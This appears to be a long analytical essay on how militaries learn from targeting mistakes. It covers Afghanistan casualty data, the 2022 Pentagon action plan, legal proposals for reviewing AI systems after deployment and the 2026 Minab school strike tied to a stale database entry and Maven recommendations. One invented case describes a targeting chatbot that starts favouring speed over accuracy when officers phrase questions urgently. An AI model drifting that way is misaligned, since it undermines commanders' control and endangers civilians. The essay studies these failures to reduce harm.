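A checker bought from another company still isn't independent if it reads the same database entry as the targeting model. Their agreement could even do harm, because an analyst who sees both systems approve the tyre warehouse has less reason to phone anyone. No published study appears to have measured how often targeting models and their checkers make the same mistakes. Engineers could start by planting false entries in a copy of the database and counting how many get past both.

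### Why forecasters and spam filters learn faster

Learning from outcomes works well in some fields. The comparison below includes weapon selection, which the US military already uses strike data to improve.

| Task | Wait for the answer | Cases with an answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rain | About a day | Nearly all, where there are gauges or radar | Instruments that the forecast can't affect |
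| Filtering spam | Minutes to days | Many delivered messages, few blocked ones | Users, who mostly judge what they see |
| Choosing a weapon | Hours to months | Strikes with usable video or logs | Recordings of the impact |
| Identifying a target | Often months or years | Few, mostly after complaints | Often the file used to choose the target |

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can soon count how many were wet. If it rained on 50, the forecasts were too high. The forecaster can record the weather each day without relying on complaints, and dry days count as much as rainy ones. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, draw a similar contrast between astronomy and predictions about people.

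Spam filtering is a better comparison for targeting because its feedback has several of the same defects. Users seldom see the messages a filter blocks, so they rarely correct the ones it blocked wrongly, and spammers change their wording to get past it. Filters improve anyway because users quickly label a huge number of messages and most mistakes do little harm. A company can also deliver a few suspect messages at random to see whether users want them, whereas an army can't test its judgments by bombing a random sample of doubtful buildings.

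### What better data collection can fix

An army could fix several of these defects without new statistics. It could mark unchecked strikes as "unchecked" instead of "successful". In the invented campaign, that would remove 80 of the 94 false successes and all 900 real ones from the training set. The other 14 false successes would stay in because reviewers had looked at those strikes and wrongly dismissed the reports. Random audits could then supply a smaller set of reliable labels. Engineers could use flight records to correct for where the drones looked, and a checker with its own sources would share fewer errors with the model it checks.

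Random selection would reduce other defects but not eliminate them. Investigators can find that a randomly chosen site is behind enemy lines, or that fire destroyed everything inside. The sites they can't investigate may well have the most errors. If they select 100 strikes, investigate 70 and find seven errors, the true number among the 100 is between seven and 37. That range is still far more informative than a file that records six errors from 1,000 strikes.

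Better records can't show whether an attack would have happened without a strike. The enemy also adapts, so even an accurate audit of last spring's strikes may be little help in recognizing this autumn's decoys. And if the army finds only a handful of errors of one kind, such as workshops mistaken for drone factories, those may be enough to warn analysts but too few to retrain a model.

Someone also has to act on the results. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system. It finds that the rules provide meaningful support for monitoring a system after purchase, but only partial guidance on detecting drift, on minimum performance and on when to retrain. Under such rules, an audit could show that one target in ten was wrong without anyone being required to change the model.

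## Changing procedures after mistakes

A military can make fewer targeting mistakes by changing its procedures, even if it keeps the same targeting model. For example, it can have pilots ask one more question before they release a bomb, or forbid strikes on buildings whose files nobody has checked for a year. The best evidence that such changes help comes from Afghanistan between 2008 and 2012, before Project Maven existed.

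### The tactical directives in Afghanistan

By 2008, air strikes that killed civilians had badly damaged relations between President Hamid Karzai and the NATO-led coalition, ISAF. In JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked for the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, reviews the coalition's attempts to fix the problem. Neither the 2005 rules for approving operations nor a 2007 directive from ISAF's commander ended the worst incidents. ISAF rewrote the directive in 2008, but a strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 showed how little progress it had made.

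General Stanley McChrystal took command weeks later and issued a new Tactical Directive in July. Sewall, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, also known as the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, found little new in the directive. One interviewee said the successive versions "are practically the same". The difference was that McChrystal kept asking his subordinates about it, in detail and case by case.

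Units well below him then changed their habits. Air squadrons reviewed all their strikes every week, including successful ones. Crews took monthly tests with invented scenarios. Before attacking, they might ask the troops on the ground whether anyone had seen a child. Some crews also asked for the initials of whoever had identified the target, a precaution they had previously used when a bomb might hit their own side.

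ISAF also began counting civilian casualties through a tracking cell that collected reports, although JCOA considers the numbers reliable only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. A unit that suspected it had hurt civilians sent a first report and then a fuller one. The rules gave little guidance on what to include, and many reports left out how the shooter had identified the target.

That was a serious gap, because JCOA names misidentification as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Misidentification seldom appears as a factor in the military's files from the later air war in Iraq and Syria. The wars were different, but ground troops in Afghanistan could also sometimes walk up to the person they had shot and discover that what they had taken for a weapon was a shovel.

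The study found that troops called any adult man a "military-age male" and might describe someone digging near a road as a bomb planter in the next radio message. These descriptions partly determined the commander's decision before he made it. A detection model that labels a vehicle "military truck" can have the same effect. An army could change the label on the screen to "truck" without retraining the model, and leave the analyst to establish whose truck it is.

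### How far casualties fell

Sewall and colleagues compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009 so that the winter lull in fighting would not distort the result. The best counts for later years come from the United Nations mission, UNAMA. Pajhwok Afghan News reported its 2012 figures. The United States Institute of Peace gives the longest comparison.

| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
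|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties from air attacks | First half of 2009 to first half of 2010 | Down about 50% | Sewall and colleagues |
| Those from fixed-wing aircraft | Same | Down 73% | Sewall and colleagues |
| Those from helicopters | Same | Down 30% | Sewall and colleagues |
| All civilian casualties caused by the coalition | 2009 to mid-2010 | Roughly level | Sewall and colleagues |
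| Casualties from international air operations | 2011 to 2012 | Down 42% | Pajhwok Afghan News |
| International forces' share of civilian deaths | 2008 to 2012 | From 39% to 9% | USIP |

The fall in air casualties between 2009 and 2010 is the most persuasive evidence for the new procedures, because it came while the coalition was sending more troops and fighting more. It could still be partly luck, since the first half of 2009 included the exceptionally bad strike at Bala Balouk, and the period after such a strike will usually look better even without new procedures. But the number of harmful air incidents, which one large strike can't inflate, also fell by roughly half. Sewall and colleagues call the fall consistent with the directive but "not necessarily causal".

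Better counting should have pushed the recorded numbers up, so the true fall may have been larger. But troops often couldn't check what they had hit. An officer in one battalion estimated that his unit could check only 10–15% of its air and artillery strikes, and the Taliban had learned to ambush the teams that came to look.

The fall in civilian casualties in 2012 is harder to credit to changes in procedure. UNAMA (2013) attributed it partly to the forces' own precautions, but also to less harm from ground fighting, fewer suicide attacks and fewer air operations. International air operations killed or injured 204 civilians in 2012, 42% fewer than the year before. If the number of operations had also dropped by 42%, each one would have been as dangerous to civilians, on average, as before. The trend also differed between weapons. CBS News' *More Afghan civilians killed by drones in 2012,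 U.N. says* reports that civilian deaths from drones rose while casualties caused by US and allied forces fell by nearly half.

USIP's percentages also require caution, because the coalition's share of deaths would fall if the Taliban killed more people. The UN counted 2,118 civilian deaths in 2008 and 2,754 in 2012. If the percentages refer to those totals, the number of deaths caused by international forces also fell, from about 830 to about 250.

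### Errors that moved to the checkpoints

The number of casualties the coalition inflicted stayed level in 2009 and early 2010 because shootings at checkpoints and near convoys increased as casualties from air attacks fell. These shootings became the largest cause of coalition-inflicted casualties in the first half of 2010. The total did fall relative to the number of troops and the amount of fighting.

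Only four of the 43 incidents that Sewall and colleagues examined began with a clear sign of hostile intent, such as a thrown rock. In the rest, soldiers were trying to tell whether a driver who didn't stop was a bomber or a man arguing with his wife. The directive focused on air power and gave them little help with this.

A new ISAF rule restricted warning shots, and commanders in the south believed that it raised casualties by removing a step between a signal and a lethal shot. The Canadians had bought green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Just before issuing them, they consulted some Afghans, who found the colour confusing because green means go.

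The study also found that joint operations with Afghan forces went better. Over four months in 2010, it counted 78 incidents in which the coalition harmed civilians. Of these, 25 took place in joint operations and 53 when coalition forces were alone. Since 58% of operations were joint, the relative risk of operating alone was:

(53 ÷ 42) ÷ (25 ÷ 58) ≈ 2.9

Afghan soldiers could talk to a frightened driver and knew what normal behaviour looked like. But the coalition may also have taken Afghan partners on its easier missions, and the database didn't record how difficult a mission was. It didn't record how many Afghans took part either, so a truly joint operation counted the same as a convoy with a few Afghan soldiers in the last vehicle.

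### The military cost

JCOA found "no apparent cost" to missions and no increase in the coalition's own casualties. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* also found no empirical evidence that protecting civilians had put US troops at great risk.

A strike on the wrong person also fails to hit the right one, so a check that prevents misidentification can raise an army's success rate. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, 20 of them on misidentified targets. It adds a check that stops 12 of the wrong strikes and, by mistake, four of the right ones. It now carries out 84 strikes, 76 of them correct, so its success rate rises from 80% to about 90%. A commander who counts only strikes will see a loss of 16. Whether the check is justified depends on who the four missed targets were.

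Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, proposes scoring accuracy and civilian harm together. For each year, analysts would check whether strikes hit their intended targets at least as often as the year before, and whether civilian casualties had got no worse. Investigators would then reconstruct individual failures, group them by cause and change the guidance. Using public data on US strikes in Yemen and Pakistan from 2012 to 2014, Lewis found that only Pakistan in 2013 passed both tests.

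Some soldiers believed the directive had cost lives. In September 2009, troops in a firefight at Ganjgal thought it was the reason they had no air support. An investigation blamed a breakdown in communications at their higher headquarters, and the directive specifically allowed force in such a situation. Mid-level commanders had sometimes added stricter rules, and troops often didn't know which restrictions came from McChrystal.

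The phrase "no apparent cost" is rightly cautious. Ground units had no standard way of reporting their operations, so analysts could measure effectiveness only roughly. Lewis was a lead analyst on the 2010 study and wrote the 2013 paper, so the two are not independent assessments. The UN's counts are independent, but they measure civilian casualties, not how well the missions went.

The strongest incentive to change may have been institutional. Two US special operations units in Afghanistan had drawn heavy criticism for civilian deaths. One reworked its targeting and reduced casualties without losing effectiveness, while the other had to give up much of its raiding and train Afghan forces instead.

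### The 2022 action plan

Militaries often failed to carry lessons from one war into the next. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis says that "the military seems to have amnesia". Forces in Afghanistan did not seem to have learned from experience with checkpoints in Iraq, and the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011 had not learned from experience with air strikes in Afghanistan.

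This was partly because, in 2010, no US organisation was responsible for analysing civilian casualties across the military, and nobody routinely checked whether a new rule had solved the problem it was meant to solve. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) cites a 2022 RAND study that still found no structure for monitoring trends, and "negligible" training in avoiding civilian harm at many US commands.

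Press investigations and the Kabul strike eventually led to a broader response, the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, the plan set out 11 objectives, ranging from leadership to data management. To address misidentification, it included training against cognitive bias and a review of how the military teaches its imagery analysts.

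Two parts of the plan mattered most for learning. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to collect lessons from every command and turn them into training and advice. A common data system was to replace files that each unit had written in its own way. With standard entries, an analyst could count how many of the last 200 cases involved an outdated record. If there were 30, the military would have grounds for a rule requiring recent photographs, and could count again a year later to see whether the rule had helped.

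The Pentagon opened the centre, placed specialists in the commands and issued the 2023 instruction that governs casualty assessments. Congress wrote the centre into law, which made it harder to abolish.

The instruction seems to have survived the cuts of 2025 and 2026, but the programme has lost many of its staff and the Army's funding for the database. The loss of the database is probably the worst for learning, because without it someone has to read the files one by one to find a pattern.

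There is little evidence on whether the plan reduced harm before the cuts, or whether the cuts have increased it. The jump in acknowledged deaths from 2024 to 2025 doesn't settle the question, because the bombing campaign in Yemen would probably have raised the toll under any policy.

Margulies argues that states already have a binding duty to make systematic efforts of this kind. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and he reads "constant" as covering an army's training and supplies as well as each attack. On that reading, a state is at fault for failing to deliver a better camera, even though the planner who had only a blurred video may be blameless. He also wants governments to set benchmarks based on their own best past performance, study how policies affect civilians, and explain their choices. Under that approach, the Pentagon would have had to explain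 why it no longer needed the database.

### Iterative Assessment

An organisation that learns from its strikes may discover that a system it has already approved is unsafe. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Many states check only once, before adopting a weapon. Others review it at several stages of development and again if they modify it. Lawyers disagree on whether the duty covers decision-support software. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, assumes that it should cover such software, and asks what happens when a problem appears only in use.

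He gives two invented cases. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because their software misreads a traditional clothing pattern when viewed from a certain angle. Testers had included typical local clothes, but not from that angle. Several platoons in the region have similar incidents, and each treats its own as an isolated accident.

The second case concerns the Targeting Adviser, a chatbot that helps officers analyse targets. It passed its tests and worked well in earlier deployments. Under pressure, officers begin to phrase their questions urgently, which leads the language model to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, a report by a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilian.

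Most rules for a second review wouldn't cover either case, because they apply when the software changes or, as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, when its mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. In both cases, the flaw was present from the start and only people's knowledge of it changed, so freezing the model's weights wouldn't help either.

Kwik proposes three connected activities:

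1. **Repeated legal review.** Reviewers treat their approval as provisional, collect data from deployment without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something new. They could ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing.
2. **Awareness across units.** Platoons share reports with each other and with their superiors, because a pattern may be visible only when someone puts the reports together.
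3. **Prompt restriction.** Commanders limit or suspend the system while engineers look for the cause.

The third step requires commanders to act before they understand the fault. In the drone case, Kwik accepts a commander who stops using the drones, uses them only after confirming that no local civilians are in the area, or keeps them for defence in places without civilians. He rejects a plan to check only that nobody is wearing distinctive clothes. Clothing is close to the real cause, but the commander has no evidence for that yet. Until engineers find the cause, the restriction should cover the broadest plausible explanation, which is that the fault is related to local civilians.

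Kwik thinks suspending the Targeting Adviser is probably the only reasonable first response. If engineers then traced the fault to urgent wording, he considers it wiser to retire the system and test it at length than to ban words such as "faster" and switch the chatbot back on, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation.

This goes beyond what Article 36 requires. The article covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, and Kwik concedes that it is hard to find a duty in it to keep reviewing the weapon afterwards. Any duty in customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol, is probably narrower. Kwik presents his framework as good practice, not existing law.

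The framework also assumes good faith, as Kwik acknowledges. Once reports show a pattern, he argues, it would be unreasonable to keep using the system unchanged. An army that cared mainly about avoiding blame would therefore have a reason not to compile the reports. The "should have known" standard weakens this incentive, but applying it requires proving what the army would have found if it had looked.

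Even an honest army could fail to learn from its mistakes, because the framework depends on finding them. Kwik calls for a robust system for tracking civilian harm and acknowledges that existing ones are weak, but he doesn't say how much harm such a system would have to detect. Suppose ten platoons in one region each carry out 20 drone strikes in a month, and the drones misidentify 10% of their targets there instead of the usual 2%. Each platoon makes two errors on average, which a commander could put down to bad luck. Together they make about 20 where headquarters would expect four, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

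If each error had only a 6% chance of being recorded, as in the earlier invented campaign, headquarters would receive about one report on average from the whole region, with a 29% chance of receiving none. Sharing reports between platoons would then achieve very little. In Kwik's second case, the warning came from outside the army, after a month.

Better tracking takes people and drones away from other work, which Kwik gives as one reason few armies do it. Automatic logs would reduce the burden, but they wouldn't show who was in the building.

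### A rule for stopping

Kwik leaves it to a reasonable commander to judge whether to restrict a system. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to make a pause mandatory. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. His immediate example is the school in Minab, where AI's role remains undisclosed. The House's defence bill wouldn't require any of these steps.

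Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering. A company that promises 99.9% of requests will succeed has an "error budget" of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. If it exceeds the budget, its engineers stop releasing new features until they fix the problem.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. An error budget usually stops new releases while the existing service keeps running, whereas Hudson's rule would switch off a system already in use. A web company also counts its failures automatically, which an army may not. If an army with a budget of 2% had a true error rate of 10% but recorded only six errors in 1,000 strikes, it would seem well within budget. Hudson's trigger, a single grave event, suits an army that misses most of its errors, because the worst ones are the hardest to hide.

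But the number of deaths is a poor guide to how faulty a system is. The same bad database entry may lead to a strike on an empty warehouse one day and a full school the next. Under Hudson's rule, the first strike would probably change nothing, although it could have revealed the fault before the second.

The most obvious military objection is that a pause would slow operations. If commanders rely on Maven to handle hundreds of targets a day, a pause could leave them unable to respond to a missile launcher that is about to fire. The strength of this objection depends on how many targets the rule would delay. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, three days would cover some 1,020 targets. If 5% of those were buildings with records more than a year old, pausing only that group would delay about 50 targets. The rule could make an exception for troops under attack, and people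 could still approve an individual target after checking it by other means.

Militaries already accept pauses to protect their own personnel. After a crash killed eight US airmen in November 2023, the Pentagon grounded all its Osprey aircraft for about three months. Maven's users have also switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. A stop rule would extend this practice to errors that harm people outside the military.

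Some advocates of civilian protection go further and deny that it slows an army down. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), published by CNA, the research organisation where Lewis works, argues that learning from civilian harm would help the United States adapt faster than its enemies in a major war. That may be right, but the evidence from Afghanistan comes from a counterinsurgency and may not apply to such a war. Sewall and colleagues themselves expected commanders to give civilian casualties less weight in a war against an equal opponent.

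**The enemy could exploit a pause**, which is a more difficult problem. If it knew that one terrible strike would switch off Maven, it would have a reason to put a command post in a school or fake evidence of a massacre. The Taliban's ambushes of damage-check teams show that fighters do study what an army routinely does after a strike. The army could keep the length and exact scope of a pause secret, and require independent reviewers to find the evidence credible first. A full casualty assessment can take months, which is too long to wait before pausing. A short, narrow pause on preliminary evidence, followed by a longer one if reviewers confirm it, would give the enemy less to gain from faking evidence.

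A pause could also make targeting worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 strikes, software chose 400 targets with an error rate of 1.5%, and people chose the rest with an error rate of 4%. If people chose those 400 targets at their usual error rate, the number of errors among them would rise from six to 16. The army should therefore carry out fewer strikes of the affected kind during a pause, or check them more slowly, instead of handing the same list to tired analysts.

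The rule would also need a condition for ending the pause. If the army had to find the exact cause first, a useful system might stay off for the rest of the war. A fixed deadline would let the system return even if the fault had not been fixed. In the tyre warehouse case, the army could require analysts using the system to reject nearly all of a test set of civilian haulage yards with outdated database entries before using it on such targets again.

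## The Minab school strike, from target file to inquiry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, and US records apparently still listed it as a military site. The case resembles the invented tyre warehouse, including the old database entry, and enough information has leaked to follow it through all five steps of a learning loop. Most of it comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has published no findings.

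### The strike and the death toll

When news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. AP (2026) describes a father who picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, puts the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 local time. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's account that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base.

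Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 175. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. By 11 March their figure was at least 175, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Washington Post, 2026). *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) still used that number in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents.

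Airwars spent months identifying 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and estimates that up to 168 people died. The UN mission also reported the figures of 157 and 123, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The lists of names deserve more weight than the early totals because many bodies were unrecognisable and the government was using the deaths for propaganda. The prosecutor's final count was lower than Airwars', though the prosecutor might have been expected to exaggerate.

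### An old entry in the target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One of The Washington Post's sources said that responsibility for the Minab site's entry probably fell to either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to DIA data that labelled the school building a military target. Officers at Central Command used this data to create the coordinates. Accounts of the label vary. One person told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

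Public images showed that the site had changed. A wall separated the building from the base by 2015 or 2016, and the building had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers had been removed, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls had been painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website.

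These signs may have been less obvious at the time than they look in hindsight. Military bases have sports fields too, and AP's analysis places the school and the base within the same walled compound. But an analyst could have seen the new wall and new entrances without recognising a school, and either was a reason to ask whether the building still belonged to the navy.

A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding didn't reach enough of the other staffs and agencies. The people who developed targets did not know about it. Collecting more intelligence would not have fixed this, because the correct information was already in the system. The building's entry should also have been reviewed at least twice between 2016 and 2026, if the three-to-five-year rule for revalidating developed targets applied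 to it.

The DIA may have neglected the entry because it had other priorities. Iran's navy had historically ranked below Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times.

### What Maven and its users did

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but it didn't establish whether Maven had recommended the school. Bloomberg reported in September that it had. According to EconoTimes's account of the Bloomberg report, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

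This is already more than anyone has established about the al-Qaim strike, where Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether Maven had assisted. Either the records have improved since 2024, or the Minab investigators asked the people who were there.

Maven recommended the site, but that alone doesn't show what Maven contributed. It may only have copied the DIA's label onto a longer list. Its ranking could still have mattered, because a doubtful site far down the list might have waited until someone had time to look at it. The published accounts don't give the school's rank, the entry's age as shown on the screen, or how long anyone spent on it.

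Several people should have checked the target. Central Command is responsible for verifying what the DIA sends, and when the data is old, officers are expected to compare it with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Lawyers review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. It is not publicly known who approved this one. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

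Some officials reportedly knew that the data was unreliable. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources attributed the decision to "expediency". The published versions don't make clear whether any warning mentioned Minab.

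Lack of time is a weak excuse for failing to check targets that had been on file for years. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An analyst spending ten minutes comparing each entry with a recent picture would have needed about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to check 1,000 targets. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Lack of time is a better excuse for the hundreds of locations that planners added in the last few weeks, but it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

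### What officials knew and what they said

The US military found out quickly that it had probably hit the school. An official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, but needed time to verify that the building was a school. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, cites officials in the inquiry as saying that the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Staff completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and these also pointed to a US strike.

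On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran", two days after Reuters had reported that investigators in an internal inquiry believed US forces were likely responsible. On 8 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was still investigating. On 9 March, Trump suggested that Iran might have used a Tomahawk, a missile it doesn't possess. The New York Times published the preliminary finding on 11 March.

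The Pentagon gave the formal investigation, which began in March, to a general from outside Central Command. According to CNN's sources, the general's team interviewed service members involved in the strike and submitted its findings to Central Command in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 24 June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July, senators demanded, within a week, the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official answered that the investigation was ongoing.

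CNN reported on 16 July that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, which DIA analysts usually carry out. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the details. CNN's sources called the stage's absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source said the review couldn't run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The DIA's director lost his job after that assessment.

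The DIA was also a questionable choice to judge this case, because its own database was under suspicion. But its analysts probably knew best which other entries had the same problem, and the independent investigation could have benefited from their help.

According to CNN's sources, Central Command also "locked down" what the interviews had revealed and gave only a few officers access, although commanders were still ordering strikes. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and 13,000 after 38 days of war. They therefore hit about 7,500 targets after the newspapers had reported the fault in the database. It is not public how many of these targets relied on equally old entries, or whether anyone rechecked those entries.

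WOKV reported in June that a draft of the annual defence bill would block much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave Congress the unredacted investigation. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to Crust News, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly finished for months. Representative Jason Crow had asked for a release date by 26 October. When O'Connor wrote on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still hadn't released the report. By comparison, the military took 19 days to admit its mistake in the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

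### Official statements and leaks

The officials who have spoken under their own names have explained very little.

| Question | US officials on the record | Unnamed US officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Cooper: the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump: "I don't think it was us" | US forces, with a Tomahawk |
| Was the school building the target? | No clear answer | Yes, under a military label |
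| Why did it have that label? | No answer | An old database entry that nobody rechecked |
| Did AI contribute? | No answer about this strike. Cooper: people always make the final decision | In March, unlikely. In September, yes, because staff trusted Maven too much |

The UN mission's inquiry is the only official one with public findings. Its report, published on 17 September, concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base explained the destruction. This agrees with the leaks and makes the strike a case of misidentification rather than harm to bystanders. A smaller warhead might have killed fewer children, but it would not have corrected the choice of target.

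The mission also judged the Americans' state of mind. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, and that the US had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The mission had less evidence on this question. It worked from satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews, and Washington did not answer its three letters, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. If CNN's account of ignored warnings is accurate, it supports the finding of recklessness. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

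According to Reuters' summary, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the officials who spoke to American newspapers described only an old label. If the Reuters account is right, some newer intelligence was also wrong, and updating the database might not have prevented the strike.

### The dispute over the cause

**Stale data** is the best-supported explanation. Unnamed officials told several news organisations about it independently, and the public images show what an up-to-date entry should have contained. A similar error happened without modern AI in 1999, when the CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data, partly from outdated maps, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Old entries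 are common in any large database, which is partly why armies check targets before a strike. Stale data therefore explains why the school was on file as a target, but not why nobody removed it.

The evidence about AI's role changed between March and September. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was more likely. Bloomberg's later sources, who had been involved in the review, named excessive trust in Maven as a contributing factor. Their account should carry more weight because investigators had interviewed the people involved by then. Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as designed, quickly passing on a wrong label, while its users assumed that anything on its list had already been checked.

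The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates this evidence. The Bloomberg investigation it relays lists AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. A former defence official also warned The Washington Post against assuming that AI was involved at all, because the US had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades. The official would have been surprised if the site hadn't already been on one.

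Staff cuts may explain why nobody caught the mistake in time. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of protected sites. But they can't explain how the entry went out of date, because the building became a school about a decade before the strike and the cuts came in 2025. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts mattered only if the centre would otherwise have corrected Minab's entry before the war.

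The main evidence that a **human decision** caused the strike is CNN's report of ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Even if he is right, the software may still have contributed, because a person can make the final decision after being misled by software. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) holds the military as a whole responsible and argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

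These explanations can all be true. An old entry may have led Maven to recommend the school, and staff in a hurry may have accepted the recommendation after the people most likely to question it had left. The sources may also have reasons to stress one cause. Supporters of Maven have an interest in blaming the data, while officers who approved the target would look better if the software had misled them.

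The withheld report should show who approved the target, when someone last reviewed the entry, what the warnings covered and whether anyone looked at a recent image. With Maven's logs, it could also show what appeared on the screen and whether the school would have been on the first day's list without the DIA's label. It covers only one strike, so it couldn't show whether Maven makes such mistakes more common. It also couldn't establish for certain what the same officers would have done with a paper list.

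### Central Command's changes

Bloomberg reported on 22 September that Central Command had tightened its procedures after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays the story, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of changes to the platform. The published description is short but specific enough to compare each change with what went wrong.

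| Reported change | Error it addresses | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies | Stale or contradictory entries | Entries that are wrong in every source Maven reads |
| Maven helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian | Misidentification | Civilian buildings that look military from above |
| Analysts get more open-source intelligence | Ignorance of civilian activity nearby | Places with little online presence |
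| Staff review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before approval | Skipped checks | Targets that commanders approve in a hurry |

The extra open-source intelligence would probably have helped most in Minab, where a search might have found the school's website. It would help less with a building that has never had a website, such as a tyre warehouse. It also works best before a war starts, since Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war. An enemy who knows about the check could create a website for a school that doesn't exist, so analysts would still need to compare what they find with imagery.

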